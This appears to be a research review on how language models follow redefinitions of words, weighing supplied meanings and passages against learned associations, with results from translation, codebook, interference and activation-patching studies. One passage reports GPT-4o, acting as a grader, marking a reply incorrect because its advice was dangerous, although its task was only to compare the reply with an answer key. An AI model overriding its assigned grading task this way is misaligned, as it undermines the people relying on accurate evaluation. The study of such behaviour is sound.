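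On the other hand, someone could easily reverse a gate's description by mistake. An engineer who wanted an AND gate would normally write "AND", so the choice of "NAND" suggests that the description is wrong. If the description came from a design document, a model that followed it without comment could help build the wrong circuit.

The test rewards accepting a premise in one question and rejecting it in another. The second question told the models to assume that A + A′ = 0, which contradicts the rules of Boolean algebra, and Claude and ChatGPT received credit for rejecting the assumption. The two questions differ in principle, because calling an AND gate "NAND" creates no contradiction, while the assumption about A does. But a model would have to recognise that difference from very short prompts, and the prompt with the premise it was supposed to reject uses the word "assume".

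A good reply to an open-ended question like the one about NAND can apply the stated definition and mention that it differs from normal usage. Many tests don't allow that comment. Wu and colleagues asked for a translation without notes, and Mishra and colleagues asked for only a category label.

Models seem to treat definitions differently from claims about the world. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models false claims, such as London being the capital of France, worded in 19 styles. Commands to remember the claim were especially persuasive, while saying it "might be" true or that someone's brother believes it had little effect. Larger models accepted the false claims less often than smaller ones, although they used new definitions more often in the translation experiment.

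The two studies' results contrast even though both included models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. Larger models may be better at distinguishing a claim they can check from a definition they can only adopt. This is a hypothesis, since neither study compared definitions with factual claims on the same task. It also fits poorly with the effects of wording in the translation experiment. Calling the definition a rule in a game makes it an obvious stipulation, yet models used it less than when it was presented as a bare dictionary entry.

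A related confusion occurs with reported beliefs. If a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks whether they believe X, it doesn't matter whether X is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) builds on earlier work that found models nevertheless answer "no" more often when X is false. Checking facts usually helps, but here it interferes with answering a question about what the user has said.

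### Earlier tests with redefined words

Tests of this kind predate the current models. In *WinoDict*, Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022) started from sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where the reader must work out who "they" are. They replaced the key word with an invented one, such as "plested", and supplied a definition. In another version, they gave the new definition to an existing word and used the invented words as a neutral control.

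The model was PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, and each question had two possible answers. On one set of sentences, it scored 95.6 percent with the original wording, 78.6 percent with invented words and 75.6 percent with redefined familiar words. On a harder set, the scores were 85.8, 68.5 and 60.4 percent, in the same order. Familiar meanings therefore interfered somewhat, but most of the drop came from having to learn any word from a definition.

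Other early results were worse for the view that capability helps, since they showed that larger models do not follow every kind of redefinition more reliably. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In more than half of the model families tested, the largest model did no better than chance. In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues assigned new values to physical constants and units of measure, and found that larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers.

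### Why translation and codebooks give different results

The translation results look incompatible with the label-reassignment tests, in which models mostly failed to follow the definitions. Differences between the models cannot fully explain this, so something about the tasks must also matter. Llama-3-8B, which was tested on both, used the new meaning in about 85 percent of its translations. With the reassigned codebooks of Mishra and colleagues, it followed the definitions for only 28 percent of protest reports, 18 percent of reports on political violence and 7 percent of sentences from party manifestos.

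One possible reason is the number of changes. A translation prompt redefines one word and leaves the rest of the language alone, whereas a reassigned codebook changes every label at once. Mishra and colleagues partly tested this by exchanging only two labels, with no demonstrations in the prompt. These are the F1 scores on their development texts, where the last column measures agreement with the exchanged definitions:

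| Model and texts | Original codebook | Two labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | .639 | .334 |
| Mistral-7B, political violence | .545 | .255 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | .682 | .498 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, political violence | .707 | .553 |

Llama-3.3-70B did fairly well when two labels were exchanged, but only 24.5 percent of its answers matched the definitions when every label changed. However, exchanging only two labels inflates the scores. Texts in the other categories keep their usual labels, so a model can label them correctly while ignoring the new definitions. If a model also tends to confuse the two exchanged labels, some of its ordinary mistakes now count as correct. These effects could account for all of Mistral-7B's scores. The number of changes probably matters for the larger model, but a better test would redefine one word, then several, then all of them within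 the same task.

The tasks also differ. In translation, the prompt supplies the English word for the redefined word in the sentence, so the model can substitute one for the other. With a reassigned codebook, the model must work out which definition fits a text and then write a label whose familiar meaning does not fit. *WinoDict* offers some evidence that substitution is easier. When the prompt explained a redefined familiar word with a synonym instead of a full definition, PaLM-540B's scores rose from 75.6 to 83.3 percent on the first set of sentences and from 60.4 to 74.7 percent on the second. Nobody has repeated this comparison in the studies of translation or codebooks, but the difference in tasks seems the most promising explanation for much of the gap.

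That explanation is incomplete, because small models applied codebook definitions fairly well when the labels were neutral placeholders. Clues to the old labels in the definitions may add to the difficulty. A definition of protest still describes marches and demonstrations when it is paired with the label MOBILIZE, and some codebook entries mention the old labels by name. A prompt saying that "butterfly" means "red grape" contains no such clues. Testing this would require rewriting the definitions to remove the clues, which neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues did.

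Prompt length looks less important, though the evidence is indirect. He and colleagues found poor results with both short and long versions of a reassigned codebook. Retrieving only the parts relevant to each text raised the average F1 to .191, but the same method reached .522 with placeholder labels. Text length does not explain the failures either. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, Mistral-7B followed the definitions least often for manifesto sentences, which had a median length of 17 words, compared with 444 for the protest reports. But even the short codebook was much longer than a one-line definition, so these comparisons do not rule out an effect of length.

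Finally, a model may treat a codebook's reassigned labels as a clerical error and restore the usual ones. The sample prompt that Mishra and colleagues published includes an instruction to read the definitions carefully, but no warning that any labels have unusual meanings. Adding such a warning would be a simple test, but none of these codebook studies reports trying it. In translation, telling models to use the definition even when it conflicts with standard Mandarin raised the rate only from 81.96 to 84.46 percent. Most models were already using the new meaning, however, so a warning might have more effect with a codebook.

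## The view that the two meanings are weighed against each other

Small changes to a prompt can shift how often a model uses a new meaning. Tentative wording did this in translation, and relabelled demonstrations did it with codebooks. These shifts are hard to explain if either the familiar meaning or the new one always prevails.

On the third view, both meanings affect the probabilities of the possible answers at once. The familiar association makes one answer more likely, the definition makes another more likely, and the reply depends on which effect is larger. If this view is right, a familiar association should reduce the defined answer's lead even when it stays ahead, and a stronger association should reduce that lead more.

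### Interference when the defined answer is still ahead

Wang tested both predictions with 176 redefined words on 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with between one and nine billion parameters. Each redefinition appeared in four formats: a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document, and a definition that applied to a single passage. Each model received 704 conflict prompts, and Wang compared each prompt with the average of six neutral controls.

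In the glossary prompt that defines "doctor" as "forest", Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had a margin of 8.03 nats. Its average margin with neutral words such as "class" was 16.64 nats, so:

interference = 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61 nats

A margin of 8.03 nats means that "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". With a neutral word, it was about 17 million times as probable, so the familiar word reduced the advantage of "forest" by a factor of roughly 5,500.

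This is an unusually large effect, since the same model's average interference was 2.56 nats. The size depended heavily on the kind of redefinition:

| Kind of redefinition | Words | Example | Familiar answer | Mean interference (nats) | Prompts with positive interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | 80 | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 70% |
| Unrelated meaning | 36 | "doctor" means "forest" | "hospital" | 3.97 | 92% |
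| Another sense or a name | 30 | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical meaning | 30 | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 84% |

In the last two groups, the definition is often a sense the word already has. "Thread", for example, refers to a kind of process in computing. On average, the models still separated the two answers better when a neutral word had the technical definition.

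Average interference was positive in all 11 models, from 1.31 nats for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 for Qwen2.5-7B, but individual results varied a lot. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, interference was positive in only 61 percent of prompts. With opposite meanings, its interference averaged −0.63 nats, meaning the familiar words slightly helped.

The game format produced the most interference, at 3.15 nats, compared with 2.06 for the glossary, 1.94 for the single passage and 1.75 for the technical document. This matches the translation experiment, where models used a definition less often when the prompt called it a rule in a language game. However, the game prompt also differed in layout, with a question and a space for the answer. Four of the 11 models also showed more interference in another format.

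These results confirm the first prediction for small open models. However, Wang reports how much the familiar word lowered the margin but not how often it put the familiar answer ahead. A loss of two nats reverses the preference if the margin starts at one, but does not change the reply if the margin starts at 16.

*MWE-ECL* (2026) provides some related evidence from a larger and newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tests phrases that have a literal and a figurative reading, with the information that settles the reading placed up to 128,000 tokens earlier. The model could retrieve that information 98.9 percent of the time, but it chose the reading that the information supported in only 80.6 percent of the 175 cases where the phrase itself suggested the other one. Results in other test conditions were as high as 100 percent. This is a looser test of the same idea because the earlier text gives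 a clue to the meaning instead of defining it.

### Stronger associations cause slightly more interference

To test the second prediction, Wang used a regression to estimate how interference changes with prior strength, the model's preference for the familiar answer without a redefinition. The regression controlled for factors including the prompt format, the kind of redefinition, word frequency, and the model's family and size. Each additional nat of prior strength was associated with 0.114 nats more interference (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15).

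Prior strength varied by more than 20 nats across the words and models. Interference rises by 0.114 nats for each nat of prior strength, so it differs by about 2.3 nats between the ends of that range, which is close to the overall average of 2.2 nats. The relationship is large enough to matter, but a word's prior strength only roughly predicts how much it will interfere.

Interference was 0.74 nats lower in instruction-tuned models and also fell with size. In the three larger pairs of models, the tuned version showed 0.41 to 1.02 nats less interference than the base version, but in the two smaller pairs it showed more, by 0.27 nats for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.89 for Gemma-2-2B. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which instruction tuning could make a model rely less on context that conflicted with its knowledge.

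Opposite meanings were an exception to the second prediction. The slope was 0.202 for unrelated meanings, 0.185 for technical meanings, and 0.150 for other senses and names. For opposites it was only 0.026, which Wang could not distinguish from zero. The upper end of the confidence interval for opposites was 0.070, below the other three slopes, so a lack of data does not explain the difference.

One possible reason is that these prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it. Another is that opposites tend to appear together in ordinary text. The word "small" may make "big" more likely as well as "tiny", so it could both support the defined answer and compete with it. Wang's later experiments on the models' internal activations used only opposites, so they cannot explain why prior strength matters in the other three groups.

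### What Bayesian updating would predict

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is a natural way to model the weighing of two sources of information. The rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the strength of the evidence. The margin is also defined in log-odds.

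Wang does not estimate an updating rule, so the calculation that follows is a separate one. Let E be the support that the definition gives "forest" over "hospital", in nats. Let S_w be the prior strength for the familiar word and S_n the prior strength for the neutral word. If the definition provides the same support in both prompts, then:

conflict margin = E − S_w

neutral margin = E − S_n

interference = (E − S_n) − (E − S_w) = S_w − S_n

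Suppose E is 10, S_w is 6 and S_n is 1. The conflict margin is then 4 and the neutral margin is 9, so the interference is 5 nats. If the familiar association were one nat stronger, the conflict margin would fall to 3 and the interference would rise to 6. Plain Bayesian updating therefore predicts a slope of 1 when the neutral prior is held fixed. The measured slope was 0.114 overall and no more than about 0.2 for any kind of redefinition.

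At face value, the models give the familiar association much less weight than this simple Bayesian reader would. Limited attention to the definition would not produce this result. Wang discusses an account by Zhu and Griffiths in which limited computation weakens the effect of new evidence but leaves the prior at full strength. That would reduce E equally in both prompts, so E would still cancel and the slope would remain 1.

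Measurement error could explain part of the gap. Prior strength comes from a single wording of the question, and random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a regression line. But for error alone to flatten a slope of 1 to 0.114, its variance would have to be nearly eight times the variance of the real differences between words, which seems too large.

The neutral prior also varies. If "hospital" is a more common word than "forest", a model will favour it after "class" as well as after "doctor". This raises S_w and S_n together and leaves the interference unchanged, which again makes the slope look flatter. Wang's control for word frequency should remove some of this effect. Asking the models about the neutral words without a definition would allow a better test, because the regression could then use S_w − S_n.

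A slope of 1 may also not be the right standard. A glossary entry stipulates a meaning, so a reader who fully accepts it has no reason to let "hospital" affect the answer and would have a slope of zero. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) similarly argues that when a model is told the probability of an event, Bayes' rule gives a definite answer only when combined with assumptions about the source. For a glossary, these would include how likely the author is to mean the definition seriously. The measured slopes are closer to what we would expect from a reader who accepts the definition than from one who treats it as ordinary evidence.

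*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five model families, larger and more capable models came closer to Bayesian updating, as measured by the correlation between expected and observed changes in belief. This correlation does not show whether the changes were the right size, because a model whose beliefs always changed by a tenth of the expected amount would still have a perfect correlation.

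The same arithmetic can describe demonstrations, since each example adds evidence for a particular mapping. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the combined support from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α), so each new example adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would provide twice the support. A repeated definition contains no new information, which may be why extra copies in a row had so little effect on translation.

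### Cue competition in psychology

Psychologists have formal theories of how an animal or a person learns to rely on one cue rather than another. The best known is the Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, which describes conditioning, where an animal learns that a signal such as a light predicts an outcome such as food. On each trial, the strength V of every cue that is present changes by:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

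Here α is how noticeable the cue is, β is the learning rate for the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The term in brackets is the prediction error, so an animal learns a lot from a surprising outcome and almost nothing from one it already expects.

The rule explains an effect called blocking. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, followed by food, and the animal learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food. In the table, αβ is 0.3, λ is 1, and each phase has eight trials. The control animals learn about an unrelated cue in the first phase.

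| | Light trained first | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the light before the tone appears | 0.942 | 0 |
| Prediction error on the first joint trial | 0.058 | 1 |
| Strength of the tone after one joint trial | 0.017 | 0.300 |
| Strength of the tone after eight joint trials | 0.029 | 0.500 |

The tone predicts food equally well for both groups, but the first group learns roughly 94 percent less about the tone. Other theories can also produce blocking. *PALMS* (2026), a program for simulating conditioning, compares the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a model based on the work of Nicholas Mackintosh, in which animals pay less attention to a cue that predicts nothing new.

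*A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) describes how the rule entered research on second-language learning and language acquisition, and notes that it is effectively identical to the Widrow–Hoff rule, an error-correction method from engineering. Language models also learn from prediction error. Each training example adjusts the model according to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the token that came next, so an example the model already predicts well changes it very little.

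The Competition Model, which Elizabeth Bates and Brian MacWhinney developed from 1982, applies a related idea to understanding sentences. Listeners use cues such as word order and verb endings to work out who did what, and they rely most on the cues with the highest validity in their language. A cue's validity is how often it is present (its availability) multiplied by how often it leads to the right interpretation when present (its reliability).

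In an invented example, a model trains on 1,000 texts that use a label, 300 of which also define it. The definition gives the right answer in all 300 texts that include it. The label's familiar meaning gives the right answer in 980 texts and conflicts with the definition in the other 20.

| Cue | Availability | Reliability | Validity | Correct when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar meaning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 of 20 |
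| Definition | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 20 of 20 |

A learner guided by overall validity would rely on the familiar meaning. Later versions of the Competition Model add conflict validity, which is how often a cue is right when it disagrees with another cue. A learner guided by conflict validity would always follow the definition, but it would have only 20 texts to learn from.

### Whether familiar names block learning from definitions

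Blocking may explain why models sometimes neglect definitions. In ordinary training data, a label like PROTEST already predicts which texts belong to the category. If a model gets most answers right from the label alone, little prediction error remains to train it to use the definition, just as little remained for learning about the tone.

The hypothesis fits the fine-tuning results of Mishra and colleagues, in which models mainly became more likely to keep the original labels. But blocking is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not train a comparison group with labels that predicted nothing.

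Two earlier studies come close to testing the hypothesis. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) trains models with full task definitions, with only the list of possible labels, or with no definition. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) divides task definitions into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input and of the output labels, to find which affect performance. Both designs can show how much a model gains from a definition, but neither varies how well the label names predict the answers during training, which is what the hypothesis is about. A direct test would train two models on the same texts and definitions, one with familiar labels and the other with uninformative ones, and then give both a new codebook in which names and definitions conflict.

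Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, instead looked for blocking among associations that a model forms within a single prompt. In one test of small trained networks, the blocking score was 0.259 with DeltaNet, a design whose update rule is mathematically the same as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but only 0.006 with softmax attention, the mechanism that most language models use to draw on earlier tokens.

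Qiao also paired a cue with one outcome five times and then with a different outcome five times. DeltaNet retained 6.5 percent of the first association, while softmax attention retained 67.6 percent and produced a mixture of the two outcomes. The mixture resembles weighing an old meaning against a new one, but both pairings were in the prompt. In a redefinition, the familiar meaning comes from the model's weights, so these experiments neither confirm nor rule out blocking during training.

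### Conflicts between a passage and remembered facts

Most research on how models weigh a prompt against their training concerns facts. Typically, a model reads a passage that contradicts something it learned in training and then answers a question about it. Two influential studies seemed to get conflicting results. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept the answer they learned in training about 47 percent of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models adopted the passage's answer about 96 percent of the time.

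Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in an existing passage with another. For example, a passage about *The Dark Knight* might name a new director but still describe Christopher Nolan's career, which points to the original answer. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer throughout. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used models from different periods, and Jeripity Venkata's experiments did not vary the quality of the passages.

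Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, developed two measures for this kind of conflict. The persuasion score measures how much a particular context changes the model's distribution over answers a:

persuasion = Σ P(a | context) × ln[P(a | context) / P(a)]

Suppose a model gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Slovenia and another city 0.1. A sentence naming the other city then changes both to 0.5. The persuasion score is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts for one question, so here it measures how easily the model changes its answer about Slovenia.

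Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues calculated these scores for 122 kinds of question, using real and invented names and six Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. Susceptibility tended to be lower when a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, with a modest correlation of −0.23. The difference between real and invented names generally grew with model size, probably because larger models had learned more about the real ones.

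The persuasion score counts any change in the distribution, so a high score does not mean that the model adopted the answer in the context. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a targeted score that measures movement toward a chosen answer. The targeted score is closer to the margin, which compares the defined answer with one competitor.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions about topics such as drug doses and sports records. The more probability a model had given its own answer, the less often it adopted the one in the document. Depending on the topic and model, a 10-percentage-point rise in that probability reduced use of the document by 1 to 4.5 points.

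The size of the alteration also mattered. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It accepted the document's figure when that was 30 mg, the correct dose, or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. A definition has no comparable limit, because "doctor" can validly be defined as "forest" however far that is from its usual meaning.

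### The task changes the balance

Jeripity Venkata tested more recent models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. In one version, the model read only the document and the question. In another, it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. A third version, with 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer:

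| Model | Document and question only | After answering first | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave its answer essentially every time. The instruction therefore mattered far more than the strength of the remembered fact for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. It mattered less for the other two. DeepSeek's figure in the middle column is low partly because about a quarter of its replies there hedged and gave neither answer.

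Remembered facts had a clearer effect once the model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then switched to the document's answer for 94.6 percent of questions about the least-read Wikipedia subjects and 71.0 percent of those about the most-read ones. This difference suggests that strong associations resist change, but it may also reflect missing knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered only 62 percent of all the questions correctly without a document, so it may have had no real knowledge of many obscure subjects. Popularity is also an imperfect measure of how firmly a model holds a fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reviews research in which another indicator predicted resistance to the context better than popularity did.

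Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the facts the same and varied the model's task. The tasks included copying a sentence from a passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, and presenting both answers. Passages that contradicted the model's own answer were either plausible or absurd. If the model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative was the planet's gravity and an absurd one was a dance party.

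Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered accuracy in every task that required the model to use what it knew or had read. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with a passage that matched its memory, 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 percent with an absurd one. When it had to answer from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with matching ones. In both cases, the wrong source influenced the model's answers despite clear instructions.

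This result is much less encouraging than Jeripity Venkata's, in which GPT-5.5 followed the document almost perfectly when it had to use nothing else. The materials may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues used full passages and asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing among four answers, and a short sentence that states the answer is easier to copy. The gap between the translation and codebook results may have a similar cause.

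Repetition had a larger effect here than in the translation experiment. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradicting passage helped models answer from it at least as much as explaining the contradiction did. Explanations also drew models away from their own knowledge more than repetition did when the task called for it.

A model's own knowledge can also affect how it grades answers. In one example, a passage recommended treating a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and the answer key was only that home treatment was possible. GPT-4o's task was to compare the reply with the key, but it marked as incorrect a reply that repeated the passage, because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 graded examples, its agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between human graders.

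For factual questions, it often makes sense to weigh the two sources, because a passage may be wrong and a model's memory may be out of date. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes that a model should keep both answers, attach a confidence to the one from memory, and make trust in the passage an explicit setting. The proposal is harder to apply to a codebook, because the researcher needs one label for each text.

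## The view that the failure lies in binding the new meaning to the word

A model can also answer wrongly because it loses track of which meaning belongs to which word. Suppose a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and "piano" as "desert", and a question asks about "doctor". The model has to keep "forest" tied to "doctor" and retrieve it when the word comes up again. If that link fails, the model may answer "hospital" because the familiar meaning of "doctor" is the only one it has left. On this fourth view, the strength of the old association explains only part of the error.

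Some codebook results fit this explanation. With the reassigned labels for political violence, most of Mistral-7B's answers matched neither the new definition nor the original label, which could happen if the model had mixed up which definition went with which label.

However, small models did fairly well with placeholder labels, so the binding explanation holds only if a familiar word is harder to tie to a new meaning than a neutral word is. Testing this requires looking inside the network, and the main method is activation patching.

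### Activation patching on one redefinition

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. At each layer, the network holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the prompt. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for a word comes to reflect the text before it. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so for single-token answers it gives the same margin as before.

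Wang patched prompts with opposite meanings, such as a game in which "small" means "big". The question asks for a synonym of "small", the defined answer is "big" and the familiar one is "tiny". With "item" as the neutral word, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt, in which "item" means "big". Save the vectors for "item" in the definition, "big" in the definition and "item" in the question.
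2. Run the model on the conflict prompt and record the margin between "big" and "tiny".
3. Run the conflict prompt again. At one chosen layer, replace the vectors for "small", "big" and the second "small" with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure the margin again.

The result is the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

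If the margin is 6 nats in the neutral prompt, 2 in the conflict prompt and 5 after patching, recovery is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the neutral margin exactly, 0 means it left the conflict margin unchanged, and a negative value means it reduced that margin further.

The vector for "big" is the most interesting of the three because the word is the same in both prompts but follows "small means" in one and "item means" in the other. Copying the vector therefore changes the contextual information stored for "big" without changing the word.

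### Restoring the lost margin

Wang tested five models with one to two billion parameters, using 32 redefinitions for each of four models and 14 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The table gives the average recovery at the layer where patching all three words worked best:

| Model | All three words | Defined word and question word | All three, with "big" taken from another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
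| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

Patching all three words restored nearly all of the lost margin, but patching only one of the two familiar words could make the margin much worse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovery was −2.46 with only the defined word patched, −2.35 with only the question word patched, and 0.89 with both patched. This is probably because, after a single patch, the definition and the question seem to be about different words, so the definition no longer applies. If so, the model does connect the two occurrences, as binding requires.

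The near-complete recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Replacing "small" with "item" in both places removes both the association with "tiny" and any special difficulty in binding a new meaning to "small", so both explanations predict that the margin will return. In three of the models, the chosen layer was only the second or third, where patching a word's vector comes close to replacing the word in the prompt. When Wang let each combination use its own best layer, patching just the two familiar words could also produce high recovery near the input.

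Adding "big" raised recovery by 0.11 to 0.36. This improvement is more informative because the word is the same across the prompts. Wang also chose the layer and the best pair on some items and tested them on others, repeating this 200 times per model. The average gain was similar, and the gain was positive in 83 to 100 percent of the splits, although the results for the two instruction-tuned models were less certain.

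So the vector for "big" carries something useful from the neutral prompt. It may contain a link that marks "big" as the meaning of the defined word, which would support the binding view. Or the vector from the conflict prompt may have absorbed associations from "small", including "tiny", and the patch may help by removing them, which would be a form of competition between meanings.

### Borrowing the defined answer from another item

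In a further test, Wang kept the two matching patches for the familiar words but took the vector for the defined answer from a different redefinition. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average was negative in every model. The separate logits show why. These are the average changes for Gemma-2-2B, in nats:

| Source of the patched vectors | Defined answer | Familiar answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
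| All from the matching neutral prompt | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Defined answer's vector from another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| All three from another item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

Every patch made the familiar answer less likely, and the unsuccessful patches did so more than the matching patch. Unlike them, the matching patch preserved the defined answer. The same pattern held in the other models, except that in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the matching patch also lowered the defined answer by 6.97 nats. It lowered the familiar answer by 11.05 nats, so the margin still recovered.

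This result shows that making the familiar answer, "tiny," less likely does not repair a redefinition if the same change makes "big" even less likely. A researcher who measured only the familiar answer would have counted the failed patches as successes.

The fall in all 142 cases is much weaker evidence about binding, because an item from elsewhere in the test usually has a different defined answer. If the borrowed vector comes from a game in which "hot" means "cold", the patched prompt resembles one that defines "item" as "cold", and nobody would expect the model to answer "big". The fall may show only that the model uses the word supplied by the definition. Wang points out that the test needs a donor with the same defined answer, so that only its context differs.

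The choice of items further limits the conclusions. Every item gave a word its opposite meaning, the one kind of redefinition in which prior strength did not predict interference. Wang also selected items where the familiar word had reduced the margin, whether or not the model preferred the wrong answer, and a smaller lead for "big" does not necessarily mean that binding failed.

### How models keep pairs together

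Research on binding began with simpler prompts that don't redefine any words. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then asked which city one of them lived in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, a model has to link each person to the right country.

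They proposed that the model adds the same kind of tag to both members of a pair. For the country in pair k, the vector would be:

vector = (part that represents the country) + (tag for pair k)

The person in the same pair receives a corresponding tag, and the model answers a question by finding the country whose tag matches. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 prompts. They then exchanged the tags without changing the people or countries. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B according to the original text:

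| Change to the tags | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchanged between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchanged between the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchanged between both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. Tags from other tasks also worked, but less well. With three people, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33, the model scored 0.88 using tags from the same task, 0.80 using tags from a task about fruit and 0.71 using tags from a task about coloured shapes.

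These results are strong evidence that models have a general way to bind words together, and the tags worked more reliably in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method. The experiments also don't show whether a strong association makes binding harder, because "Alice" isn't already associated with a country other than France.

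Later work revised the account of what the tags contain. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the model's activations mainly encodes the order of the pairs and is crucial for recalling which item goes with which. Relying on order works less well in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combine three methods: using a pair's position, looking up the word in the question, and following a direct pointer to the answer.

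Their patching experiment is a useful model for tests of redefinition because each method would produce a different answer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second prompt, Ann is in second place and loves pie, and the question is about her. The researchers copy the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first. If the vector carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the answer, "pie".

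With 20 groups of words, position was the main influence on the model's behaviour at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of it in the middle. Many of the answers that no method predicted came from nearby groups. Adding 10,000 tokens of unrelated text also made position less precise for groups early in the prompt and weakened lookup by word. With a long glossary, the model could similarly take a meaning from a neighbouring entry. This would be a failure of binding even if none of the words had a strong familiar meaning.

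### Heads that promote remembered or supplied answers

Other researchers have looked for the competition, mostly using facts. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital. They did the same for every country in their data, using every other country's capital. They looked for memory heads, which raise the remembered answer "Warsaw" relative to "London", and in-context heads, which do the opposite.

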